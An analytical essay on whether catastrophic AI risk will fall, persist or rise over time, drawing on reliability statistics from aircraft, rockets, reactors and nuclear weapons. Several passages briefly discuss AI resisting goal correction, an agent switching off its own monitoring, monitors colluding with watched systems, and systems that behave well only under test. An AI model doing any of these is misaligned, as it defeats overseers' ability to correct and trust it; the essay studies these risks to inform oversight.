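Competition can raise the hazard even if no firm becomes less careful. Suppose careful firms do 90% of all AI work and grow by 2% a year, while careless firms do the other 10% and grow by 5%. After 100 years, the careless firms do 67% of the work. If the hazard is proportional to their share, and would be 1% a year if they did all the work, it rises from 0.1% to 0.67% a year. The safest firms lose share here, unlike in Proschan's air-conditioner data, where the least reliable systems dropped out of the record.

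The goals of AI systems may change too. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI that begins with good goals may rewrite itself or build a successor, and the new version may interpret those goals differently. Fixing the goals permanently would prevent this, but it would also prevent people from correcting a mistake they discovered later. Growiec and Prettner want AI whose goals stay stable through self-improvement and remain open to correction, but they think AI will tend to resist correction.

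The comparison with mechanical wear fails in two ways. Software does not wear out, so an unchanged copy of a model will work in 50 years exactly as it does today, although the world may no longer resemble the one it was trained for. Institutions, unlike worn bearings, can also recover, because a government can train new inspectors, rewrite a law or break up a company. The hazard therefore rises because of neglect rather than age, and people can reverse institutional decline if they notice it in time.

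Replacing an AI model is also a less reliable way to prevent failures than replacing a worn aircraft part, because the new model may bring new defects.

Barak thinks AI could strengthen oversight instead of weakening it. An AI monitor can read every document in an archive, so officials can't hide wrongdoing by producing more paperwork than people can read. It can also examine secret material and then have its memory erased. This would work only if the monitors did not conspire with the systems they were watching, and if courts, legislatures and journalists had access to strong AI. Barak warns that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI.

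### A hazard that grows with the economy

Growiec and Prettner model a scenario in which the hazard rises because AI makes the economy grow. AI has taken control of the economy and pursues human welfare, but its goals became fixed before anyone realised that growth had dangerous side effects, so it does nothing to reduce them. These side effects might include new weapons, pollution, or psychological damage from living without a purpose.

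In one version, the yearly hazard is

m = ε · log C

where C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and ε sets the strength of the effect. If consumption starts at C = 1 and grows at a constant rate g, then log C equals gt and the hazard is εgt. It rises in a straight line, as in a Weibull model with k = 2. Extinction is eventually certain, and humanity's expected lifespan after AI takes control is

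√(π/(2εg))

where π is now the usual 3.14. With ε = 0.001, the expected lifespan is 177 years if the economy grows by 5% a year, and 72 years if it grows by 30%. Only 1% of the hazard over 200 years falls in the first 20.

The other version puts a ceiling on the hazard, however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept a ceiling of up to 0.0088% a year, or about one in 11,400, in return for 30% growth. The same planner would accept a single, immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%. At that discount rate, a lasting hazard is about as bad as 32 years of the same hazard all at once. In the version without a ceiling, the planner would reject AI unless ε were almost exactly zero.

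These results show how harmful a growing hazard would be, but they are not evidence that the hazard will grow. Growiec and Prettner chose the formulas rather than estimating them from data, and extinction is certain only because the AI never responds to the danger. If the AI's goals could be corrected, Growiec and Prettner would expect it to spend more on safety as the danger became clear, and the hazard would rise and then fall, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

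### Permanent protection and its dangers

A sufficiently strong and lasting authority could counter all four sources of danger. It could stop the development of new generations of AI, keep dangerous tools from most people, rebuild weakened institutions and prevent careless firms from driving out careful ones. Nielsen expects rival groups to build superintelligence and come into conflict, unless one organisation with aligned AI achieves "totalitarian dominance". Growiec and Prettner think one AI may well come to dominate the others, because software is easy to copy and small advantages in intelligence compound.

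But such an authority, like Bostrom's singleton, could be impossible to remove. Past dictators needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people could refuse orders or join a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state run by AI would not depend on people in this way. It could detect opposition early, before the opposition became a threat, and might come to put its own survival above its citizens' interests. Barak opposes handing control either to a supposedly good AI or to a small group of people, even if everyone else would be materially well off.

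Creating such an authority would replace a persistent hazard with a transition risk. If the hazard would otherwise be 0.5% a year for the last 180 years of a 200-year period, the chance of catastrophe in those 180 years would be 59%. An authority that removed this hazard completely would reduce the risk over that period as long as its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny was below 59%. With a hazard of 0.05% a year, that chance would have to be below 9%. Institutions that citizens can still vote out are less likely to become permanent tyrannies, but voters could also dismantle the safeguards, so some yearly hazard would remain.

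## How to tell the shape from few events

The most obvious evidence about the shape of the hazard is that no catastrophe has happened yet. This evidence is weak, and for the first few decades it can count against the view that the danger will pass quickly.

### What survival shows

Two hypothetical hazard curves start when the first advanced AI arrives. The front-loaded curve is 5% a year for ten years and 0.01% a year after that, and the persistent curve is 1% a year throughout. The chance of surviving the first decade is e^(−0.5), or 61%, on the front-loaded curve and e^(−0.1), or 90%, on the persistent one. Someone who starts with even odds between the curves and survives the decade should multiply the odds on the front-loaded curve by the ratio of these chances, about 0.67, which lowers its probability from 50% to 40%.

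From then on, each quiet year favours the front-loaded curve, but only by about 1%, so the odds take about 40 more years to return to even. The probability of the front-loaded curve reaches 62% a century after the start and 95% after about 350 years. If the hazard were 1% a year, civilisation would have only a 3% chance of surviving that long.

Survival is weak evidence about the shape of the hazard because it only favours whichever curve has had the smaller area under it so far. At year 50 the two areas are equal, so surviving until then doesn't favour either curve, however different their shapes. A front-loaded curve has most of its area in the early years, so surviving them is mild evidence against it.

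The dates of failures are much more informative than an absence of failures. A catastrophe in year five would favour the front-loaded curve by about four to one, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. Historians have many such dates for past societies. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a survival analysis of premodern states, found that their risk of ending rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off.

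Decisions about AI cannot wait for this kind of evidence. The chance of catastrophe by year 50 is 40% on either curve, so survivors would be back to their original odds on which curve is right. By then, the decade when precautions would have mattered most on the front-loaded curve would also be long past.

### Counting smaller failures

Smaller failures happen often enough for us to count them. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes a precursor as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one. If precursors share causes with catastrophe, a trend in their frequency is evidence about the hazard curve.

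The usual model for repeated failures is a power law, in which the expected number of failures by time t is

M(t) = a·t^b

The exponent b works like the shape parameter k in the Weibull model, so a value below 1 means a falling failure rate, but it describes a system that people repair and return to service. In tests where engineers are fixing faults as they find them, b is typically between 0.4 and 0.7, according to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*. If observers watch for a period T and see n failures at times t_1 to t_n, they can estimate b as

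b = n / Σ ln(T/t_i)

A failure near the start of the period adds a lot to the sum and one near the end adds almost nothing, so failures clustered early give a low estimate of the shape. When the rate is constant, each failure adds 1 on average, and the estimate is near 1.

If the power law holds, 2b times the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which gives an exact interval for b. With ten failures and an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 1.20. Each doubling of time cuts the failure rate by 37% at the low end and raises it by 15% at the high end, so ten failures are too few to rule out a constant or rising rate at this estimate. With 30 failures and the same estimate, the interval narrows to between 0.47 and 0.97, which rules out both.

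Thirty is optimistic because estimates scatter around the true value. If b is 0.7, observers with 30 failures have only slightly better than an even chance of excluding a constant rate, and they need about 60 for a four-in-five chance. The formula also tends to overestimate b when failures are few, as the software company ReliaSoft explains in *Unbiasing Beta for the Crow-AMSAA (NHPP) Model*. NIST corrects for this by replacing n with n − 1, which lowers an estimate of 0.7 from ten failures to 0.63 but leaves the interval unchanged.

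A steep fall takes fewer failures to detect. In one of NIST's examples, a system tested for 1,500 hours failed five times in the first 389 hours and five times in the remaining 1,111. The corrected estimate of b is 0.48, and the same method gives a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.92, which is entirely below 1, the value for a constant failure rate. Chance can still produce misleading clusters. NIST's *NHPP power law* includes a simulation with b set to 0.4, so the failure rate falls throughout. Nine failures occurred by time 3,427, none in the next 8,400 units of time, and then four in 3,200. Someone who started watching after the first nine could wrongly conclude that the system was deteriorating.

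Even a well-established b of 0.7 would not make a hazard front-loaded, because only 20% of the failures would occur in the first tenth of the period. Under NIST's model, the failure rate stops falling when people stop making improvements. A low b is therefore evidence that repairs are working now, and forecasting a further fall requires a reason to expect more repairs.

### Correcting the count

These estimates assume that a failure means the same thing throughout the record. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the method, *Power law model* (2013), assumes the data come from one item, or from identical items working under the same conditions and load. AI systems in public use do not meet that assumption, so analysts have to correct the failure count before they look for a trend.

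**Exposure.** Suppose people record 10, 14, 20 and 28 failures in four successive years, while use of the systems doubles every year. The yearly count nearly triples, but failures per unit of use fall by about 30% a year. The product is improving even though society has more failures to cope with each year. To test whether the product is improving, analysts can replace time with cumulative use in the formula for b. To estimate the hazard per calendar year, they have to multiply the failure rate per unit of use by that year's use. Users may also give better systems harder tasks, which can hide an improvement unless analysts compare performance on a fixed set of tasks.

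A count includes only the failures that someone notices and reports. If the true number halves while the share reported rises from 20% to 80%, the count doubles. A change of definition can also make the count fall when little else has changed. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives yearly counts from a US programme that studies near-accidents at nuclear power stations. The count fell from 63 in 1987 to 32 in 1988, but the 1988 figure left out events with less than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. By that standard, the 1987 count was 33, almost the same as in 1988. A regulator could measure the share of AI failures that companies report by planting test incidents and counting how many are reported.

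Failures can become more dangerous without becoming more frequent. Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, study floods, storms and other events whose size has a rising trend, and warn that ignoring the trend can make a defence look far more reliable than it is. In the simplest version of their model, the chance that an event exceeds a size x is e^(−x/m), where m is the average size. Suppose one event in 1,000 is now large enough to cause a disaster. If the average size grows by half, one in 100 will be that large, and the number of events would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of disasters the same.

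The clock restarts whenever a developer releases a new model. Suppose each model has a b of 0.5 and ten failures in its first year, and a new one replaces it every year. Half of each model's failures come in its first three months, so its own record shows a steep fall, but the yearly count stays at ten. An analyst who pools five years of records will find a b close to 1, while one who studies a single model will find 0.5. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013) warns engineers not to use a fitted curve to assess the latest configuration or to extrapolate if changes in configuration spoil the fit. It is more useful to compare models at the same age and the same amount of use. If successive models have ten, eight and six failures in their first year, developers are carrying lessons over from one to the next.

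After all four corrections, a fall can still come from the worst systems dropping out of the record, as in Proschan's air-conditioner data.

### When a near miss is evidence about a catastrophe

Since the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to use small failures to estimate the risk of rare disasters. In 1978, a committee that had reviewed the first major study of reactor risk urged the NRC to make more use of operating records. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

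The programme depends on a law that requires nuclear plants to report every failure of a safety function. The NRC also has inspectors stationed at each plant who would notice an omission, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Analysts discard most of the reports and examine the rest with a risk model of the plant, which sets out the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the chance that it would lead to core damage. For faulty equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally sets the threshold for a precursor at one in a million, and classes an event as "significant" at one in 1,000.

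In a simplified example of the calculation, a plant loses outside power. It has two emergency generators that each fail one time in 100, and if both fail, operators restore power in time in nine cases out of ten. If the generators fail independently, the chance of core damage is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 100,000. But if 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance is about six in 100,000. The result depends heavily on whether the remaining barriers share a weakness.

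Weighting events by severity can reverse the impression given by a simple count. Sattison reports that the precursors of 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, and those of 1980 and 1981 implied 0.16. The estimated risk fell by a factor of 14, although the number of precursors per year did not. He attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. He also warns against reading an overall trend into the programme's reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its selection criteria and models.

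The latest decade shows how little even a good programme can establish when the worst events are rare. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period, with no significant trend within the decade. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, so on average each carried roughly 67 times as much risk as one of the others. Hunter takes the absence of rising trends as a sign that oversight remains effective. That inference is reasonable for the number of precursors, since 74 events are enough to detect a large change. It is weaker for total risk, which depends mostly on two events, too few to establish a trend.

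The method works because small events are steps on known paths to core damage, and because analysts can estimate the chance that the remaining barriers fail. An AI agent that switches off its own monitoring has taken a step that would also help a rogue AI escape human control. A chatbot that invents a legal citation probably hasn't taken such a step, and a million such errors may be only weak evidence about the danger of catastrophe. Even for the agent, analysts would need to estimate how likely the other safeguards are to fail once monitoring has failed, and nobody has a tested model of AI catastrophe for doing that. The safeguards may also share a weakness, as the two generators do. For example, if one copy of an AI model checks another copy's work, the same defect could disable both.

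If MIRI is right that a capable AI, unlike a generator, may behave well only while people are testing it, a fall in precursors could mean that the systems have become better at hiding them. Observers would need evidence that does not depend on the AI's cooperation, such as records from outside the system or tests of whether monitors catch planted faults. Some routes to catastrophe may also have no close precursors. Nielsen's example was a cheap weapon that nobody has discovered yet.

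Precursors seem more useful in hindsight than they are, because investigators can find warning signs before almost any accident, but the same signs may have appeared thousands of times without one. The useful figure is the proportion of small events that could have become large ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives such figures for the NRC's programme. Of 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, 262 had more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. For 26 the chance was above one in 1,000, and for three it was above one in ten. An AI incident programme could group incidents by their chance of leading to disaster in the same way, then check whether the repairs that remove small failures also reduce the number of incidents in the most dangerous groups. If they don't, the small failures and the large ones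 probably have different causes.

### How much the assumed shape matters

Even good data on early failures would leave most of the long-term hazard to assumption. In a 2026 paper, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez estimates the chance that civilisation will suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question the paper calls "deliberately ill-posed". It compares three kinds of hazard model:

- a time of perils;
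- a model in which society moves at random between conditions that each carry their own risks of collapse;
- a causal model in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop.

The paper bases the natural background risk on humanity's long record of survival and adjusts its models to fit forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median chance of collapse over 1,000 years still ranges from about 0.01 to 0.49 across the models. Spread evenly, that is a yearly hazard of between about one in 100,000 and one in 1,500. The gap between models is larger than the uncertainty within any of them. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-term risk mostly reflects the model structure its author chose.

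The forecasts do little to narrow this range because they constrain the area under the hazard curve only up to 2100. The model determines the area over the following nine centuries. Natural risk is the exception, because people have survived it for hundreds of thousands of years. Part of the range probably reflects an assumption that people have already made advanced AI safe, rather than the shape of the hazard, because the lowest figure comes from a version the paper labels "post-alignment".

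### What each pattern predicts

Neither survival nor long-range forecasts can settle the question soon, so the best evidence will come from several measurements taken together. Incident counts describe systems that people already use. The rows below on model generations, access and oversight are more informative about later decades, because they concern the processes that would make the hazard fall, hold steady or rise. A single row can mislead. Failures per unit of use might fall under all three patterns, and the yearly hazard depends on whether they fall faster than use grows. The hazard could also grow despite strong oversight if dangerous tools spread beyond the organisations that regulators oversee.

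| Observation | Front-loaded hazard | Persistent, level hazard | Persistent, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures per unit of use | Fall faster than use grows | Fall about as fast as use grows | Rise, or fall more slowly than use grows |
| Severity | The worst failures become less likely to escalate | No lasting trend | The worst failures become more likely to escalate |
| Repair time | Shortens, and the same faults stop recurring | Stays about the same, as new faults replace old ones | Lengthens as people lose skills or cannot do without the system |
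| Risk per model generation, at equal age and use | Falls quickly towards zero | Stays about the same, if the gap between releases does too | Rises with capability |
| Spread of access to dangerous tools | Stays limited, or defences improve faster than access spreads | Defences only keep pace | The number of capable groups grows faster than defences improve |
| Strength of oversight, measured by the share of planted faults that monitors catch | Rises even as systems become more capable | Keeps pace with new capabilities without getting ahead | Falls as systems outgrow their monitors or institutions decay |

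## Failure records of aircraft parts, rockets, reactors and nuclear weapons

Some older technologies have failure records long enough to show how their hazard changed over decades. New rockets, nuclear reactors and most kinds of aircraft part failed less often after an early period, though their failure rates levelled off above zero. Nuclear weapons accidents became rare, but the danger of nuclear war has kept changing with politics.

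### Aircraft parts

Airlines used to overhaul parts at fixed ages because they assumed older parts were more likely to fail. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines checked that assumption against airline records in a 1978 report for the US Department of Defense. They found six patterns in how the hazard rate changed with age. WBDG, a US guide to building design, gives the share of items that followed each pattern in the United data and in two later studies.

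| Pattern | United Airlines, 1968 | Swedish study, 1973 | US Navy, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High at first, then level or slowly rising | 68% | 66% | 29% |
| Level throughout | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| Low when new, then quickly rising to a level rate | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| Rising gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Level, then rising sharply | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| Full bathtub curve | 4% | 3% | 3% |

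The widely quoted figures of 4% for the bathtub curve and 68% for early failures followed by a level rate are therefore correct for United, but they are shares of items rather than failures. A part that almost never breaks counts as much as one that breaks every month. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) states that random failures were 77% to 92% of all failures in the three studies. But those numbers are the sums of the top three rows, so they are also shares of items, and they include the items with many early failures. AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* says the airline percentages exclude structural parts such as wing spars, which weaken with age.

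A complex item rarely has one wear-out age, because it contains hundreds of parts that fail for different reasons at different times. NASA describes a test in which engineers ran 30 ball bearings until they failed, and even though the bearings were identical, their lives differed too widely for any replacement schedule to work well. Overhauls can also do harm, because taking apart and rebuilding a reliable machine brings back the early failures of a new one.

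These findings changed how airlines maintained their aircraft. According to AVweb, the original programme for the Douglas DC-8 required scheduled overhauls of 339 items, while the programme for the larger DC-10 required seven. Mechanics now look for signs that a part is about to fail. If a crack usually becomes detectable 100 hours before the part breaks, they inspect the part about every 50 hours. Designers also duplicated essential functions so that an aircraft could keep flying after a failure.

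The Navy's results differ partly because its records start late. *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* explains that crews test and run in equipment before a vessel enters service, so many early failures are never recorded. A hazard can therefore look level if its early peak came before record-keeping began. The paper also attributes the larger share of wear-out partly to corrosion at sea.

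In the most common pattern for airline parts, the hazard falls and then stays level or slowly rises. The percentages don't show how high the early peak was or how long it lasted, so we can't tell from them whether most failures came early.

### Rockets

Failure rates fall more steeply for new rockets. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) lists up to the first five flights of each of 22 new rockets launched between 1990 and October 2013. Some had not yet flown five times, and others never would. The right-hand column covers only the 12 that flew at least five times.

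| Flight | Failures, all new rockets | Failures, the 12 that flew five times |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 22 (50%) | 6 of 12 |
| Second | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 12 |
| Third | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 12 |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 1 of 12 |
| Fifth | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 12 |

The fall persists in the right-hand column, where the same 12 rockets make every flight, so it does not come only from companies abandoning bad designs. If the 13 failures had been scattered at random over those 60 flights, the chance of six or more occurring on first flights would be only about 1.5%. Five of the ten rockets that had not flown five times failed on their first flight, which is no higher a rate than among the 12. Choosing rockets that reached a fifth flight favours companies that recovered from early failures, so the true fall may be somewhat gentler.

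Rockets most likely become more reliable with experience because engineers fix the faults behind earlier failures. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets to a corroded nut, fuel sloshing in a tank and a collision between two stages. Engineers corrected each fault, and the next two flights succeeded. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the US government on launches, uses the records of more than 800 American and European missions to predict reliability. It finds that a rocket family's experience is one of the best predictors of its future success, and attributes the improvement to people finding and correcting defects.

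Companies also carry lessons from one rocket to the next. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) found 15 failures (10%) in 151 first and second flights by American developers that had already launched successfully at least five times. The failure rate for the first two flights in Seradata's list was 40%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Cross and Vesely also counted new versions of existing rockets. Such versions are an important way for experienced developers to reduce risk, because they change some components and keep others that have already worked.

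Cross and Vesely also estimate that a hypothetical new rocket, more complex than average, has a 13.4% chance of failing on its first flight and a 1.3% chance of failing on its eleventh if the first ten succeed. The drop is weaker evidence of repair than it looks, because the estimates closely follow the formula a/(b + t) from the earlier discussion of uncertainty, with a = 0.15, b = 1.1 and t the number of successful flights, and so would fall even if nobody had repaired anything.

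Mature rockets can still get worse, and a proven design stays reliable only if people keep building it correctly. The American Atlas rocket succeeded in 74% of its first 50 launches, 90% of its fourth 50 and 88% of its fifth. Two of the later losses, ten flights apart, had the same cause: an upper-stage engine could freeze while crews were preparing it for launch. Engineers changed the equipment and the procedure, and the problem did not recur. The launch right after the second loss also failed, because of a badly tightened screw, but all of the sixth 50 launches succeeded. Russia's Proton rocket had flown more than 250 times when it failed twice because workers had left debris in its engines.

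The latest example is United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket. Smith (2026), in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*, reports that booster nozzles malfunctioned on its second and fourth flights, though it delivered its cargo both times. Its fifth flight, on 15 November 2026, failed and lost 40 satellites. Wall (2026), in *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch*, reports early indications that booster performance was low from just after liftoff, but these don't establish that the nozzles failed again. Counting serious faults gives three in five flights, while counting only lost missions gives four successes followed by a failure and misses the warning from the two earlier faults.

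Across all rockets, failures have become much less common. Jonathan's Space Pages, a running count of launches, records eight failures in 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, or 2.4%, compared with 5.5% since spaceflight began. Part of that fall comes from better rockets and part from the growing share of flights made by mature rockets.

### Nuclear reactors

Reactor accidents are so rare that the answer depends heavily on which ones we count. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts three significant accidents in over 18,500 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 6,200 reactor-years, but with only three events, the 95% interval runs from about one per 30,000 to one per 2,100.

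Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. At the current 450 reactor-years per year, that rate would mean a core melt about every four years. But most of the ten happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors. So the average rate has fallen partly because the kinds of reactor in use have changed, and partly because people have made reactors safer.

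Smaller accidents provide more data. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, summarises a study of 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found that the accident rate fell from the late 1970s and again after Chernobyl, then stayed at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. Both WISE and an industry body cite evidence that serious accidents are infrequent, but the level rate since Chernobyl is a reason not to expect them to disappear.

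The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that significant events fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, an average of about 14% a year. Most of these events were much smaller than the accidents above. *OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019)* also describes how safety improved over successive generations of reactor design, using estimates of how often their cores would be damaged. Those estimates come largely from models of the plants, because no generation has had enough accidents to measure its rate directly.

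The history of major reactor accidents suggests that the nuclear industry learned most when it shared information. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the problem and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the Three Mile Island operators. After the accident, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and circulate such warnings.

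Chernobyl followed the same pattern. Soviet engineers had noticed in 1983 that inserting the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. The Chernobyl crew did not know this when they tried to shut the reactor down in 1986. Engineers later modified the remaining reactors of the same type. Those repairs could not have prevented the accident at Fukushima, where a tsunami flooded the backup generators and disabled several safeguards at once.

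So far, ageing has not reversed the improvement at American reactors. Most of them date from the 1970s and 1980s, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the average number of significant events has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years. Operators inspect their plants and replace parts as large as steam generators.

The parts may still be wearing out. In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Age also doesn't reliably predict where damage will appear. In 2021 the French operator EDF found cracks in the cooling pipes of some of its newest reactors, where the layout of the pipes mattered more than their age. Continued safety depends on inspectors finding such damage in time, and some parts, above all the reactor vessel, are extremely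 hard to replace.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980. Nineteen happened in the 1950s and twelve in the 1960s. The only later one was in 1980, when a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. None caused a nuclear explosion. But when a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to detonate, and a single switch may have prevented it from exploding.

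Accidents with nuclear weapons were strongly front-loaded, but largely because the air force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Most of the accidents involved aircraft. The air force flew these round-the-clock missions during the 1960s and ended them after one of the bombers crashed in Greenland in January 1968. Better safety devices made each weapon less likely to explode by accident, while ending the flights reduced the number of chances for an accident.

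Near misses that could have started a war follow a different pattern. Several occurred between 1979 and 1983, more than 30 years after the first atomic bombs, when tension between the United States and the Soviet Union was severe. In November 1979 an American warning centre mistook a training exercise for a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. Other near misses fell outside this cluster. The Cuban missile crisis came in 1962, and in January 1995 Russian commanders briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

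Secrecy makes any trend in these events hard to measure. Few people knew until 2002 that the officers of a Soviet submarine had considered firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis. The US government did not release its main review of the 1983 war scare until 2015. If near misses happened at a steady rate and each stayed secret for 30 years, historians in 2026 would know of none after 1996 and might conclude that the danger had ended. Records are also much fuller for the United States than for Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Even the American list of 32 accidents leaves out many lesser events. Documents released later record at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968.

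Some improvements after the early Cold War lasted. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, and the United States fitted many weapons with coded locks, though these measures did not prevent the false alarms of 1979 to 1983. The world's stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But political agreements can lapse, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The evidence supports a lasting fall in accidents, but it fits a risk of nuclear war that rises and falls with politics better than one that ended with the early Cold War.

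### What a lasting fall depends on

Five conditions help explain why some of these hazards fell and stayed low. To learn from a failure, people must survive it, know that it happened, and be able to find its cause. The design must also stay in use long enough for a repair to matter, and its operator must have a strong reason to make that repair.

| Condition | Aircraft parts | Rockets | Reactors | Nuclear weapons |
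|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are survivable | Usually, thanks to backup systems | Yes, when nobody is aboard | Usually, though the worst do lasting damage | So far for accidents, but perhaps not for a war |
| Failures are visible | Yes | Yes | Where operators must report them | Often not for decades |
| People can find the cause | Usually | Usually, from flight data | Usually | More easily for accidents than for crises |
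| Designs stay fixed | For years | Often for dozens of flights | For decades | The weapons do, but politics does not |
| Someone must make repairs | Airlines, by law | Launch companies, to keep customers | Operators, to keep their licences | Armed forces for accidents, but no one authority for relations between states |

*U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* describes how engineers have to match each failure to a particular component, find out when that component entered service, and count all the similar components that did not fail. Without those steps, they can't tell whether a part fails often because it is wearing out or only because there are many of them in service.

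### Which conditions hold for advanced AI

People can survive and learn from most failures of today's AI systems. They could not learn in this way from an existential catastrophe, so experience would help prevent one only if smaller failures share its causes. Backup systems might make more AI failures survivable, but copies of one model share its defects and could fail together, much as one flood disabled several generators at Fukushima.

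AI failures are easy to see when a program crashes or gives an obviously wrong answer, but harder when it gives bad advice to someone who can't check it. Finding the cause is easier in one way than it is for a rocket, because developers can keep a complete record of what a system did and run the same model again, while a rocket's engineers may have only flight data and wreckage. But developers may not be able to find which part of the network caused the behaviour. If they retrain the model until the behaviour stops, they may not know whether they have removed the defect or only one way of triggering it.

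A fixed design is the condition AI meets least well, because developers often replace their models. Each replacement restarts the early period of higher hazard, so a lasting fall in hazard depends on how much of what developers learn from one model carries over to the next. The lower failure rate of experienced rocket companies is a reason for hope, but those companies often kept most of a working design and changed a few parts, whereas retraining a model can change its behaviour in many areas at once.

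Developers also have more reason to fix some failures than others. A launch company that loses satellites may lose its customers, and an AI company whose product makes serious errors faces similar pressure. The pressure is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when the danger is a small chance of a disaster that has never happened. For this reason, aviation and nuclear power rely on regulators, who can ground an aircraft or close a reactor until its operator repairs it.

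### Machines that pursue goals

A more basic objection is that these machines have no goals. A rocket engine behaves the same way whether or not engineers are watching. If a defect causes a failure in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in 500 independent tests is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But if an AI system can recognise tests and misbehaves only outside them, no number of tests will reveal the defect. Repairs could even make matters worse by training the system to avoid detection.

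Advanced AI may also help to build its own successors. It could find and repair defects much faster than human engineers, but it could also replace each design sooner, leaving less time to learn about it. Aircraft parts and reactors do not design their successors, so we cannot learn from their failure records which effect would be larger.

This objection weakens the comparison without showing that the hazard from AI will persist. Many AI failures are ordinary mistakes, for which engineering experience is still a good guide. People have also reduced dangers that come from opponents with goals. Hijackings of American airliners fell sharply after airports began screening all passengers in 1973. But in September 2001, hijackers armed with small blades used the aircraft themselves as weapons, which neither screening nor crew training had been designed to prevent. A long quiet period is weaker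 evidence of safety against an opponent that adapts than it is for a machine, because the opponent may be looking for a method that existing defences don't cover.

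## Failure rates of AI agents, driverless cars and successive models

AI systems now have failure records, and the hazard can fall on one measure of time while it rises on another. An agent may become more or less likely to fail as it works through a task, a fleet of driverless cars may crash more or less often as it covers more miles, and a new model may deceive its users more or less often than the one it replaces.

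### Within a task

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) warns that this is not the length of time an AI can work on its own.

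Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern would arise if tasks had many steps, each step carried the same chance of a fatal error, and agents rarely recovered from their mistakes. The model implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise. The model fitted human workers less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours,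 but they completed more than 20%.

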